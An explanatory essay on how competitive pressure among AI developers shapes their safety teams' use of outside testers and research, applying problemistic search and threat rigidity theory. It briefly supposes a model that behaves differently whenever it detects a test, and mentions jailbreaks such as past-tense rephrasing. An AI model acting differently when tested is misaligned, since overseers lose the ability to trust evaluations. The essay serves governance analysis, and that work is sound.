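# How competitive pressure affects information gathering and safety practice within AI developers

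## Safety teams, outside information and competitive pressure

AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train and release advanced general-purpose AI models. A developer's safety team is the staff who assess the harm a model could do and try to reduce it, whether they work in one department or several. They can learn part of what they need to know by testing the model themselves. The rest is outside information, meaning information about hazards or safeguards that comes from people who are not on the developer's staff. For example, a university group might find a way around a safeguard, or a user might report that a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice.

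The same companies compete for customers, researchers and capital. Whether that rivalry narrows or widens the range of outside information that reaches their safety teams is an open question. It matters because a company cannot act on a hazard that only outsiders know about. Suppose independent researchers have been sharing a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its restrictions) for a month, and nobody at the developer has heard of it. Even very careful reviewers would approve the model's release with that vulnerability still in place.

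Outsiders also lack information that developers have. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, point out that developers know what data they trained on, which safety problems turned up during development and how their models did in internal tests, but that much of this never leaves the company. Outsiders therefore often look for hazards without knowing where the developer has already looked.

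### From a trained model to a release

Many developers set down their rules in a safety framework, a published document that sets out which safeguards the company will apply when a model reaches a given level of dangerous capability. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the clearest account of the working steps, and OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach in May 2026.

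Under that framework, staff start with a threat model, an account of how a capability could lead to severe harm. OpenAI defines "severe" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Staff then run automated tests whose scores serve as a proxy for the dangerous ability, since nobody can test directly whether a model would help someone release a pathogen. They report the scores to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company. The panel can decide whether the model has crossed a danger threshold, or it can ask for a "deep dive", which may mean experts attacking the model by hand, a laboratory study, or an assessment by outsiders. If the model is over the threshold, staff write a second report on the safeguards, and the panel judges whether these reduce the risk enough.

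The panel only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the decision and may do so without the panel, though the board can reverse it. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member responsible for the policy, similarly make the final decision on whether the company has assessed the risks adequately. They need explicit approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, when the case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that other developers' systems pose much of the risk anyway.

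So at both companies, the safety team normally presents its findings as advice to the executives who make the decision, and those executives are also responsible for the company's commercial position. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this a structural conflict of interest. It says the conflict creates internal pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early, but gives no figures for how often this happens.

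A developer usually publishes a system card with a release, describing the model's tests and safeguards. The safety team keeps working after the release because some failures only show up once many people use the model.

### The outside sources

Published research is the easiest source to get, since anyone on the team can read it. It sometimes reveals very simple failures. Bengio and colleagues, for example, mention researchers who got past safety training by rephrasing harmful requests in the past tense. But academics mostly study models already in public use, so a team can learn about a type of failure from a paper without learning whether its next model has it.

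The team needs an outside tester for that, meaning a person or body independent of the developer that examines its models or its safety practice. Few organisations specialise in this work. Brundage and colleagues name METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, along with two government institutes, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Most outside testers get brief access to a model through the same kind of connection that customers use, while an embedded evaluator has continuing access much like an employee's.

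Government institutes do some of the same testing, and governments also hold knowledge that no private body can supply. OpenAI says nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and it plans to consult US national security officials on how to assess that risk. Subject experts can help with other questions. For example, a virologist who knows little about language models may still be the right person to ask whether a model's laboratory advice would work.

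Users and victims report problems through complaints, incident databases and bug bounties, which are payments for finding and reporting flaws. Victims are harder to hear from than users. When someone uses a model to make a sexual image of another person without consent, the person harmed may never have been a customer and may not know which company's model was involved. Bengio and colleagues see the general lack of incident reporting as one reason it is hard to tell how well current safety practices work.

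Safety teams also learn from rival developers, which share more than might be expected. Rivals publish frameworks and system cards, and some exchange safety information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. OpenAI acknowledges that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's and that its criteria for choosing which dangers to track draw partly on Meta's framework. OpenAI and Anthropic have also tested each other's models.

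Developers largely decide how much outside information their safety teams use. OpenAI commits to having outsiders evaluate a model only if it judges that the release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". Anthropic expects that it will usually seek comments from trusted outsiders on its risk reports. It commits to a full external review only when the Trust asks for one, or when a report covers models that have crossed its threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits details that matter to judging the risk. Optional steps are easier to drop than compulsory ones when time is short, so if competitive pressure affects the use of outside information at all, it is likely to affect these optional reviews.

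### Breadth, depth and uptake

"More outside information" can mean at least three things. Breadth is how many different outside sources a team uses, depth is how much time and access each source gets, and uptake is whether the findings change a decision. One of these can increase while another decreases.

A safety team spends 100 hours on outside information before a release, split equally between four sources: published research, an outside tester, a government institute and a panel of biologists. Before the next release it spends 120 hours, but 70 per cent of them go to the outside tester and 10 per cent to each of the others. To put a number on breadth, take each source's share of the hours, square it, add up the squares and divide one by the total:

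N = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + p₄²)

Economists use the same sum of squares to measure market concentration. N, the "effective number" of sources, is the number of equally used sources that would give the same concentration.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total hours | 100 | 120 |
| Hours per source | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 84, 12, 12, 12 |
| Sum of squared shares | 4 × 0.0625 = 0.25 | 0.49 + 3 × 0.01 = 0.52 |
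| Effective number of sources | 4.0 | about 1.9 |

Total hours have risen by a fifth, but effective breadth has fallen by more than half. Depth has risen steeply for the tester and halved for every other source. The company can still truthfully list four outside sources in its system card, so a reader who counts names would see no change.

The formula treats all hours as equally useful, but the biologists might need fifteen hours just to agree on what to test, in which case twelve would be of no use. It also counts two testers who run the same set of questions as two sources. Concentrating on one tester may be the right choice if that tester has found something alarming and the team wants to investigate it fully. A fall in N is therefore only a reason to ask what the team has stopped hearing.

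Hours of testing also don't measure whether a developer acts on what testers find. The tester's 84 hours could produce a finding that arrives a day after the launch, while a single email from a stranger could stop a release. Brundage and colleagues report that the British and American government institutes found safety problems in unreleased models, which the developers then fixed before release. Cases where nothing changed are harder to interpret, because the tester may have found nothing serious, or the company may have heard the finding and gone ahead. Even when testers find nothing serious, Bengio and colleagues warn that this does not show that the risks are low, particularly if the testers had little access or few resources.

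Time spent on one kind of testing can crowd out another. In 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its comprehensive assessments from three months of accumulated improvements to six. It explained that the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more thorough testing and better methods. Anthropic had set the three-month schedule itself, so the episode is evidence of scarce staff time but doesn't show whether competition contributed.

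### Hazards and rivals

A company can also gather a lot of outside information but learn little about danger. Staff may use the same websites and conferences to learn about hazards, such as what a model could do wrong and which safeguards fail, and about rivals' progress, such as when a competitor will launch, how its model scores and how much computing power it has bought. Both take up working hours. A company that fears falling behind could read far more about its rivals than it used to while its safety team hears from fewer testers and experts. It would still seem more open if openness were measured by the number of outside contacts.

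Outside information here means information a developer can use to improve safety, not information about how it compares with its rivals. Some sources contain both. A rival's system card, for example, reports how good the model is and which attacks got through. Its contents can sensibly be sorted by what each item would lead the developer to change. A newly discovered attack would lead it to change a test or a safeguard, while a benchmark score would more likely lead it to change a launch date.

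Developers also consider rivals' progress when making safety decisions, which blurs the line further. OpenAI has its advisory panel weigh the risk that other companies' models already pose, along with any public evidence of their safeguards. Anthropic commits, in some circumstances, to publishing what it knows about how its models' capabilities and safeguards compare with competitors'. This is defensible because the danger from one more model depends on what is already available. But it also means a safety team can spend time studying competitors, for reasons its own rules endorse, without learning anything new about its own model.

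### Competitive pressure and its traces

Competitive pressure is what a developer expects to lose by falling behind its rivals. Bengio and colleagues describe the basic mechanism, in which a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to one that does not. Researchers outside the company cannot observe what its executives expect, so they have to infer it from things they can see, four of which are worth following.

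Counting close rivals requires a definition of "close". One could count the developers that meet Brundage and colleagues' definition of frontier AI, which covers general-purpose systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best available. But they wrote that definition to decide which companies need audits, and companies release several models in a year. A cut-off of three or six months might track competitive pressure better.

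A second sign of competitive pressure is the size of the lead, in benchmark points or months. Public scores measure it imperfectly because leading developers have internal models more capable than the ones they sell. The companies themselves have trouble judging it. Anthropic, for example, has made certain promises that apply only when it is clearly ahead, and admits that it will often lack the information to know whether it is. The effect of a lead also depends on a company's position, since a long one may relax the leader and alarm everyone else.

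The time between releases is the easiest to measure, since launch dates are public, but it is also easy to misread. OpenAI attributed its faster pace in 2025 to advances in reasoning, which let it add capabilities with less training than before. It responded by relying on automated tests that could keep up, with periodic deeper checks. A shorter interval can therefore leave outsiders less time even when no rival caused it, and a study that used release dates alone would not separate competitive pressure from other causes.

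Dependence on investors adds to competitive pressure. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and Bengio and colleagues cite estimates that the cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, which would take the largest training runs past $1 billion by 2027. A developer that cannot pay for this out of revenue has to keep convincing investors that it is near the front of the field. Legal duties may weaken this pressure. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), the agreements under which two US state attorneys general let OpenAI restructure require its directors to consider only the company's mission in safety and security decisions. If the directors comply, this duty protects their decisions from investor pressure, but it does less to protect choices made by more junior staff, such as which testers to call and how long to give them.

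No published study appears to have compared measures like these with what a safety team reads, whom it consults and what it changes as a result. Organisational theory supports two opposing predictions. Threat rigidity is the tendency of people, groups and organisations under threat to process less information, centralise control and fall back on familiar routines. Research on it suggests that as competitive pressure rises, safety teams will use fewer outside sources and act on less of what they hear. Problemistic search is the search for solutions that begins when results fall below a target, starting close to the symptom. Research on it suggests that as pressure exposes shortfalls, safety teams will look for answers, and will go further outside the company when nearby solutions do not work.

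## Two theories of how organisations search under pressure, 1963 to 1981

Richard Cyert and James March set out the theory of problemistic search in their 1963 book *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm*. They wanted to describe what managers in real companies do, whereas economists usually treated a company as a single decision-maker that knew its options and chose the most profitable one. Cyert and March saw a company as a coalition of people with different goals, who have limited time to gather information and will settle for an option that is good enough. These people mostly look for new options when something has gone wrong.

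### Targets and shortfalls

In Cyert and March's theory, managers treat a result as a failure when it falls below the aspiration level, which is the result the organisation considers good enough. If that level is 80, they will count 81 and 95 as successes and 79 as a failure, even though 79 and 81 are nearly the same. Sinha, Bromiley and Joseph write in *Aspiration Adaptation* that managers tend to leave things as they are when results are above the aspiration level, and to search in the area of the failure for a way to do better when results are below it.

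Cyert and March called one kind of search simple-minded because people begin by assuming that the cause of a problem lies near the symptom and that the remedy will resemble what they already do. Suppose a chatbot starts recommending dangerous doses of a common painkiller. Its developer would probably begin with the answers about painkillers, perhaps by adding a filter or training the model on corrected examples. If the bad answers continued, staff might check whether other medical advice had the same fault, then whether a recent change in training had caused it. Eventually they might ask a hospital pharmacist how patients phrase such questions.

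A safety team that consults nobody outside the company in the first week after a bad result is therefore behaving much as Cyert and March would expect. It may never consult the pharmacist, because it stops searching once the result is back on target. De Schryver, in *The Problem of Unobservables in Organizational Learning Theories*, notes that an imperfect solution close at hand tends to displace a distant one that might be better. In this case, the filter could stop the complaints about painkillers without fixing the underlying fault.

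Managers can also close the gap without improving anything. De Schryver points out that bad results may lead them to lower the target or to agree on an explanation of why the results don't matter. The company has then responded to its shortfall without its safety team learning anything from outside.

### How rivals move the target

Cyert and March proposed that an organisation sets its next target from three numbers: its last target, its own last result and the last results of comparable organisations. As an equation, the rule is a weighted sum:

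A(new) = a₁ × A(last) + a₂ × P + a₃ × C, where a₁ + a₂ + a₃ = 1

A is the target, P is the organisation's own result and C is the result of comparable organisations. Luo and Shinkle (2024) interpret each weight as the attention or importance that managers give to that number. a₃ is small in a company that cares mostly about its own history and large in one that watches its rivals closely.

A hypothetical AI developer measures safety by the percentage of attempted jailbreaks its model resists. Its last target was 80 and its model scored 75. The weights are 0.5 for the last target, 0.2 for its own result and 0.3 for rivals' results. Its next model also scores 75, so the two cases below differ only in how well rivals did.

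| | Rivals score 95 | Rivals score 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Last target: 0.5 × 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Own last result: 0.2 × 75 | 15 | 15 |
| Rivals' results: 0.3 × C | 28.5 | 18 |
| New target | 83.5 | 73 |
| Own next result | 75 | 75 |
| Outcome | 8.5 below target, search starts | 2 above target, no search |

The company scored 75, five points below its old target of 80. If its rivals are careless, its target falls below 75 by the next release, and the same score counts as a success even though the model is just as easy to attack. The gap grows to 8.5 points if its rivals are careful. The new target would be exactly 75 if rivals scored about 66.7, so the company falls short only when they score higher than that.

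If nothing else changes, the effect grows with each round. With rivals at 95, the target climbs from 83.5 to 85.25 and eventually settles at 87. With rivals at 60, it falls to 69.5 and settles at 66. By then the company could let its own score slip several points before anyone thought there was a problem.

So a company can search more or less depending on how its rivals handle safety. A developer that publishes a strong safety result may prompt its competitors to search more, and one that cuts corners may give them an excuse to search less. Rivalry could therefore improve or degrade safety practice across an industry, depending on what the companies see each other doing.

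Because the weights add up to one, the new target can't be higher than the highest of the three numbers or lower than the lowest. If a company's last target, its own result and its rivals' results are all 60, the next target is also 60. Sixty might be dangerously low, but the equation has no term for the harm a successful attack would do. An accident could enter the equation as a bad result, but only after somebody has been hurt. When every company in an industry is equally unsafe, comparison with rivals gives none of them a reason to search.

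The equation simplifies the book's theory. Sinha and colleagues point out that Cyert and March also expected managers to shift their attention between their own record and the industry's, depending on whether they had met their last target. Fixed weights can't represent that shift. When Sinha and colleagues compared the rule with the targets that student teams set in a business simulation, other models fitted better and the weights did not add up to one. The example therefore illustrates a mechanism, but its numbers don't predict how a real safety team would behave.

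### One goal at a time

A company has targets for many things besides safety. Cyert and March thought managers seldom work out how to trade conflicting goals against each other, and instead deal with them in turn. A factory under pressure both to keep production steady and to satisfy customers might do one for a while and then the other, so its managers never decide how to balance the two.

A shortfall draws an AI developer's attention to the goal it has missed. Suppose a rival releases a model that is much better at writing software. The developer is now below its target for coding, so its staff search for better training data, hire specialists and study the rival's published results. If its model's score for resisting jailbreaks is still above target, none of this needs to involve the safety team. Even if that score is also too low, managers may decide to deal with coding first.

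Rivalry over capability therefore need not prompt any search about safety. For that to happen, managers must also compare their company with rivals on safety, which requires comparable figures. Sinha and colleagues note that such figures are easy to find in banking, where regulators demand them, but may be impossible to find in industries with many closely held companies. AI developers are somewhere in between. They often report capability on shared benchmarks, but a safety score in one company's system card may come from a test that no other company uses. A manager could therefore know precisely how far the company trails its rivals in coding but only roughly how it compares on safety.

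People inside the company may not agree that there is a shortfall. De Schryver considers two managers with different targets, and the same reasoning applies to safety. If the head of the safety team wants a score of 90 and the head of product is content with 70, the head of safety will see a score of 80 as a failure and the head of product will see it as a success. Later results will settle the matter if the score rises above 90 or drops below 70. While it stays between the two, they may disagree indefinitely, since each can pick the recent or favourable figures that support their view. In Cyert and March's theory, managers usually end such disputes with a compromise that enough of the coalition can accept, perhaps a few extra days with an outside tester but no delay to the launch.

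Cyert and March also described search that happens without a shortfall. They called spare money and staff time "slack", and thought successful organisations would use some of it to explore things that solve no urgent problem. A developer with a comfortable lead might fund university research into a hazard that its models do not yet pose. If competition used up that slack, the company would lose this sort of outside information even while it searched hard for solutions to its immediate problems. However, De Schryver adds that success also makes people defend the existing strategy, so extra money doesn't guarantee that they will be open-minded.

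### What a threat does to people, groups and organisations

The theory of threat rigidity comes from a 1981 article by Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton. According to Psych Safety's *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, a summary of the article for practitioners, a threat to someone's vital interests narrows attention, and people take in information through fewer channels. Control also tightens, as influence passes to fewer people higher up the hierarchy. Both changes push the person, group or organisation towards its dominant response, the one it has learned best and used most often.

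For individuals, the evidence came largely from experiments on stress in the 1940s and 1950s. An anxious person attends to fewer things and relies more on habit. At an AI developer, a tester who has two days instead of two weeks to examine a model might run the attacks she knows by heart and not get round to reading a colleague's paper about a new one, even though nobody told her to ignore it.

Staw, Sandelands and Dutton drew on research into cohesion and conformity to predict that a group facing an outside threat it believes it can beat would pull together behind its leaders. Members would press each other to agree, pay little attention to unusual solutions and play down dissenting views. To them, this may well feel like loyalty and good teamwork. The psychologist Irving Janis had blamed similar failures on excessive cohesion, which he said produced "groupthink". Staw and his co-authors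 observed that all of Janis's cases also involved an external threat, and they cited an experiment in which making a group more cohesive did not worsen its decisions. They suspected that the threat caused both the cohesion and the failures.

For whole organisations they used studies of crisis and retrenchment. Leaders under threat centralise decisions, restrict information and concentrate on efficiency. De Schryver argues that leaders have to force this on their staff, because they are defending a strategy that recent results don't support. Enforcement takes effort, so he expects it mainly after a sudden run of bad news makes leaders afraid of losing control. They may then remove or overrule managers who disagree. He also describes tightly connected parts of the organisation growing closer while weak links dissolve. An outside tester with a short contract and no colleagues in the building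 is one such weak link. Ending the contract also saves money, so a finance director could do it for reasons unrelated to the tester's findings.

De Schryver stresses that Staw, Sandelands and Dutton had in mind any situation that feels threatening, so the threat does not have to endanger the company's survival. A rival's successful launch could count, even for a company with enough money to operate for years.

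### When rigidity reverses, and when it helps

In their 1981 article, Staw, Sandelands and Dutton predicted that if members of a threatened group blame the threat on failings inside the group, or expect to lose, cohesion will fall, dissent will appear and the leaders' control will loosen. People often cite the article for the simpler claim that threatened groups close ranks.

Competitors and accidents might therefore affect a developer in opposite ways. Staff can easily see a rival's launch as an outside threat that they could beat by working harder, and the theory predicts conformity under these conditions. If the company's own model causes serious harm, staff may blame their own managers or methods, and people who had kept quiet may start to object. They would not necessarily listen to more outsiders, since a team busy arguing over whose fault it was could hear less from outside than before.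 The response to a rival should also vary with the company's position, since staff at a developer that is hopelessly behind may stop rallying round its leaders.

Staw, Sandelands and Dutton thought rigidity could increase both an organisation's chance of surviving and its chance of collapse. When conditions change gradually, a response that worked last time may be right again, and concentrating on it saves time. But after a radical change, old lessons no longer apply and rigidity makes the threat worse. A later review, *Mitigating maladaptive threat rigidity responses to crisis*, likewise distinguishes learned responses, which can work well, from rigid responses to a large, unforeseen and new threat, which often do harm.

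A safety team short of time might do well to run only its standard tests if the next model has the same weaknesses as the last one. The same choice would be dangerous if the new model had learned to behave differently whenever it detected a test. The threat that worries the company may also differ from the hazard it needs to examine. A rival's launch is a familiar commercial threat, and the familiar response is to shorten the schedule and rely on routine checks. That response could be a reasonable way to compete and still leave the team using old tests on a new kind of hazard.

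Organisations can train people to respond less rigidly. Plotnick and Turoff (2009), in *Reexamining threat rigidity*, recommend the principles of high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous operations with few accidents, and of crew resource management, training developed in aviation to improve how crews communicate and share decisions. If they are right, two AI developers under the same competitive pressure could respond quite differently because only one had trained for it.

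The article's evidence is indirect, because Staw, Sandelands and Dutton collected no new data. The studies they reviewed used overlapping but different ideas of threat and control, which they admitted made their conclusions more speculative than they would have liked. An experiment on a stressed student is, by itself, weak evidence about a company with thousands of employees. The parallel between the three levels was plausible but needed testing, and DeBode and Mazzei (2025), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, still ask for research clarifying which threats produce rigid responses.

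### Telling the theories apart

Both theories describe organisations that seldom try anything new. De Schryver presents the main difference as when they are most likely to explore. Cyert and March expected exploration to be most likely when results are poor. Staw, Sandelands and Dutton expected poor results to suppress it, so exploration would be more likely when results are good and leaders relax their control. The theories also differ over how people come to act together. In Cyert and March's account, people bargain until they agree, while Staw, Sandelands and Dutton expected leaders to impose agreement when the organisation is threatened.

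A single observation will rarely show which theory fits. In the first weeks after a bad result, a team conducting problemistic search looks for solutions close to its current practice and may talk to fewer outsiders than usual, as a rigid team would. If the shortfall persists, the first team should search more widely, while the rigid team should keep to familiar methods for as long as the threat lasts. A researcher would need to follow the same developer over several releases and know whether its managers had quietly lowered the target.

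The theories might also apply to different degrees of pressure. Zeijen (2025), in *Signposts for problemistic search*, distinguishes two levels of performance that guide search, the aspiration level and the point at which the organisation's survival is at stake. A company that has narrowly missed a target might explore, while one close to bankruptcy might stick to what it knows. De Schryver warns against separating the theories this way, because the 1981 argument also covered small threats.

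De Schryver doubts that anyone can directly observe some of what the theories describe, such as a restriction on information processing or a conflict that people have not voiced. He recommends looking at what people at different levels do, such as whether senior executives or middle managers withhold information. If only middle managers do, they may be acting for their own reasons, and the case would not support threat rigidity as a theory of organisations.

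Neither theory was about AI developers or safety teams, so the predictions below are inferences. The predictions from problemistic search assume that the company has missed a safety target but still holds itself to that target. The predictions from threat rigidity assume that the company's leaders blame an outside rival and expect to win.

| | Problemistic search predicts | Evidence against it | Threat rigidity predicts | Evidence against it |
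|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | The team starts with its usual sources and adds unfamiliar ones if the shortfall persists | The shortfall lasts for several releases and the team consults nobody new | The team drops outside sources and keeps the most familiar | The team consults more kinds of outsider as the threat grows |
| Depth | Sources close to the failure get more time and access | Time and access stay the same in the area that failed | Outsiders get less time overall, and familiar ones keep most of it | Unfamiliar testers get more time and access under threat |
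| Uptake | Managers act on findings that help them reach the target, then stop searching | Managers ignore a workable remedy for the shortfall | Managers accept findings that fit their plans and dismiss those that challenge them | Managers change a launch because of an unwelcome finding |
| Who decides | Managers with different goals bargain until enough of them agree | Senior executives impose a plan over the others' objections | A few senior executives take over decisions that others used to make | Senior executives give the safety team more authority as the threat grows |

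## Tests of the theories on groups and companies, 1985 to 2025

Deborah Gladstein and Nora Reilly published an early direct test of threat rigidity in 1985. They watched 24 groups play Tycoon, a business simulation, and compared how the groups made decisions under lower and higher levels of threat. In 1981, Staw, Sandelands and Dutton had predicted that groups under threat would process less information and tighten control, as two parts of one response. Groups under more threat did process less information, but influence did not shift towards a few members, so the result supported only half of the prediction.

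If safety teams behave like the Tycoon groups, a team under pressure could consult fewer outsiders while its members still made decisions together much as before. An observer who checked only whether executives had taken over the team's decisions would miss the change.

### Stress and other people's answers

*Group Decision Making Under Stress* (Driskell and Salas, 1991) tested whether authority centralises under stress. If it does, leaders should listen less to their juniors, and juniors should defer more to their leaders. Some earlier experiments had suggested instead that stressed people of every rank listen more.

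The experimenters recruited 78 male students at a US Navy technical school. Each student believed he was working with a partner on closed-circuit television, though the partner was a recording. Some students saw a lieutenant, who outranked them, as their partner, and others saw a seaman, whom they outranked. To create stress, the experimenters told some students that a little tear gas would enter the room during the task, though they never released any, and that only the student's own final score would count for the team.

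The student looked at 25 slides, each showing two checkerboard patterns, and judged which pattern had more white. For each slide, he gave an answer, saw his partner's, and then made a final choice. The experimenters had picked patterns that people could not tell apart and had arranged for the partner to disagree most of the time. They recorded the percentage of disagreements after which the student kept his own answer. Subtracting that percentage from 100 gives the percentage in which he gave way.

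| Student's rank | Gave way without stress | Gave way under stress |
|---|---|---|
| Below his partner's | 43.0% | 58.9% |
| Above his partner's | 26.7% | 40.5% |

The figure for the higher-ranked students rose under stress by about 14 percentage points, nearly as much as the figure for the lower-ranked students. The centralisation hypothesis predicted that it would fall. Driskell and Salas suggest that people want to check their judgement against someone else's when a mistake would have serious consequences and they have no objective standard to use. They also suggest that people under stress want to share the responsibility. An executive with that motive might commission an outside review mainly so that someone else can be blamed if something goes wrong.

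This is more compatible with the Tycoon result than it seems. The partner's answer appeared on the screen without the student having to ask for it, whereas a safety team has to find a tester, agree on access and wait for the findings. The navy experiment is therefore evidence about whether people use the information they receive, but it provides very little evidence about how many sources they consult. A team could drop three of its four outside sources and pay more attention to the one it kept. Driskell and Salas suggest that a stressed leader in a large organisation might similarly rely on a few trusted subordinates, but a leader in a group of two has only one person to listen to.

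They also point out that the tear gas would have come however well the students did, while a crew in a cockpit emergency can end the danger by performing well. Competitive pressure is partly like the cockpit emergency, since a developer can relieve it for a while by launching sooner. The experiment does not show how people behave when cutting a check short itself reduces the stress.

The students' deference to a lieutenant is also relevant to AI developers, because a safety team usually advises executives who outrank it. Driskell and Salas cite a flight simulator experiment in which captains pretended to be partly incapacitated during the final approach. A quarter of the flights "crashed" because the first officer did not take control. Crew members have also withheld useful information from their captains in real emergencies. An outside tester's warning could fail in the same way if it reaches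 a junior employee who doesn't press the people deciding about the launch to act on it.

### Cohesion, reputation and rivalry between groups

Staw, Sandelands and Dutton had suspected that outside threats, rather than cohesion, caused the failures that Janis called groupthink. Turner, Pratkanis, Probasco and Leve (1992) varied both in a series of experiments. Groups made poor decisions when the experimenters both gave them a shared label, to make them more cohesive, and threatened the members' self-esteem. Groups under the same conditions did better when the experimenters gave them an excuse in advance for performing badly. Members without an excuse seem to have protected their image at the expense of solving the problem. Employees who expect a bad safety finding to embarrass them may have a similar reason not to look for one.

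In *Perceived Threat, Cohesion, and Group Problem Solving in Intergroup Conflict*, Rempel and Fisher (1997) put 31 groups of male college students through a strategic simulation of conflict between groups. This came closer to competition than the earlier experiments, in which the threat did not come from a rival group. Large increases in perceived threat were associated with worse problem solving whether or not cohesion had also risen, which fits the suspicion of 1981. However, groups that reported high and rising cohesion also got worse at solving problems, even without a large increase in threat. Rempel and Fisher relied partly on the students' own reports, so some groups may have felt more threatened because they were doing badly.

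### Faster learning, less exploring

In experiments on individuals for a doctoral thesis, Laycock compared repeated choices made with and without a threat. In one task, threatened participants scored lower, took longer to improve and reacted more to short-term rewards. They were also less likely to stick with the same choice, which is the opposite of what threat rigidity would predict.

In another task, the better option changed from time to time and the feedback was sometimes misleading. Researchers commonly describe behaviour in such tasks with two equations. One says how a person revises the value V of an option after receiving a reward R:

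V(new) = V(old) + α × (R − V(old))

The learning rate, α, is the share of the surprise that the person absorbs. Suppose that somebody values an option at 0.5 and then receives a reward of 1. With a learning rate of 0.2 the value rises to 0.6, and with a rate of 0.6 it rises to 0.8. The other equation gives the probability of choosing option A over option B:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (V(A) − V(B))))

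β, the inverse temperature, measures how consistently the person picks the option that currently looks best. If A is worth 0.6 and B is worth 0.4, someone with a β of 2 chooses A about 60 per cent of the time, and someone with a β of 10 about 88 per cent.

Laycock estimated that participants under threat changed their minds faster but chose options that looked worse at the time less often. Laycock presents this as evidence against threat rigidity, which seems right for learning from feedback but less clearly right for exploring. By analogy, a threatened safety team might react strongly to its latest test result and still see no reason to try an unfamiliar tester.

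### Employees of rival companies

Unlike companies, groups of students in a simulation have no customers or investors, and their members can't resign to join the other side. Hallila (2024), in *Essays on intrafirm and interfirm competition*, reviewed 90 articles on competition between groups from the previous six decades. He found little work on how competition between companies affects the way their employees compete. He doubts that the findings on groups apply directly to companies, because employees pursue careers outside their company, companies have more complicated incentives, and the same companies compete for years.

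Hallila then studied a real industry with Hans Frankort and Paolo Aversa, using records of every rider in the MotoGP motorcycle championship from 2004 to 2020. They expected riders whose team faced a competitive threat to be less aggressive towards teammates and more aggressive towards other teams' riders. When the team had an opportunity to move up, they expected riders to be more aggressive towards both. The data largely supported these predictions.

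So a threat may make colleagues cooperate more, while an opportunity to overtake a rival may make them compete with each other. The effect on a safety team is hard to predict. Product staff might share information with it more readily, or the team might raise fewer objections to be good colleagues. Hallila measured competitive behaviour, not the use of information, and racing teams have little in common with AI developers apart from the rivalry.

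### Where executives look

Richard Daft, Juhani Sormunen and Don Parks (1988) asked the chief executives of 50 manufacturing companies how they kept track of conditions outside their companies. The study covered six sectors: customers, competitors, the economy, technology, regulation and society. The executives gathered information more often about sectors they saw as important and uncertain, which favours the view that pressure widens information gathering. Executives at high-performing companies responded to uncertainty by gathering information more often and more broadly than those at low-performing ones.

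The executives faced more strategic uncertainty from customers, competitors and the economy than from technology, regulation or society. If executives at AI developers are similar, competitive pressure would mostly lead them to scan more for news of competitors and customers, not of hazards. The interviews also don't show whether broad scanning made companies successful or whether successful companies could afford to scan more broadly.

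Richard D'Aveni and Ian MacMillan (1990) studied companies in much worse trouble, comparing letters that managers of 57 bankrupt companies had sent to shareholders with letters from 57 similar companies that survived. When demand fell, the survivors' managers paid more attention to the critical parts of the outside environment. Managers of the failing companies neglected customers and markets and wrote more about internal matters and the supply of inputs. This looks like rigidity, but managers also write these letters to persuade shareholders, so they may have left out problems they knew about.

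Pressure may also change whom executives listen to. *Heavy lies the crown* (Mannor, Wowak and colleagues, 2016) used data on 84 top executives of large organisations, gathered from the executives, their teams, and their friends and families. According to the Mendoza School of Business, where some of the researchers worked, anxious chief executives in difficult situations were more likely to surround themselves with loyalists. They also took fewer risks. The preference for loyalists resembles what Driskell and Salas had suspected of leaders in large organisations, and it would probably make executives less likely to accept unwelcome findings. Taking fewer risks could help or harm safety, since an anxious executive might delay a dangerous launch or avoid letting an unfamiliar tester look for problems.

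### Losing resources and losing control

Threat rigidity seems to contradict prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 theory that people take more risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain. For example, many people would rather take a 50% chance of losing $1,000 than lose $500 for certain.

In *Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities* (2001), Chattopadhyay, Glick and Huber separated the kinds of threat to which each theory applies and tested whether an organisation's characteristics changed its response. Threats had the effects that earlier literature predicted, including those that depended on the organisation's characteristics, but opportunities did not.

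George, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2006), in *Cognitive Underpinnings of Institutional Persistence and Change*, explain when prospect theory and threat rigidity each apply. Prospect theory applies mainly to losses of tangible resources, such as money, when people can describe their options and roughly how risky each one is. Managers facing such a loss search harder and consider less familiar solutions. Threat rigidity applies mainly to a loss of control, when managers don't understand how their actions affect the outcome and return to established routines to regain some sense of control. The paper mentions a university that adopted new budgeting practices when it risked losing funding, and activist organisations that adopted conventional procedures to keep control. It adds that the theories converge when the loss and the uncertainty are both extreme, so even a financial threat can produce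 rigidity if it is severe enough.

In earlier studies, managers' ratings of the two kinds of threat correlated at 0.50 to 0.56. The ratings therefore shared only about 25 to 31 per cent of their variation, so managers often saw one kind of threat without much of the other. A rival's new model could threaten an AI developer in either way. If the rival takes customers by charging less, executives can estimate the lost revenue and look for remedies. If nobody at the developer understands how the rival built the model or what it will release next, the loss of control may matter more. By this account, the same launch could widen the search at one company and narrow it at another, though neither reaction needs to involve safety.

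When managers can't tell which kind of threat they face, George and colleagues expect them to respond to both at once, with largely unrelated substantive and symbolic actions. Counting an AI developer's announcements would then be a poor way to judge its practice. The developer might announce a new outside review programme while its staff kept using the old tests, or quietly adopt a tester's methods while defending its existing policy in public.

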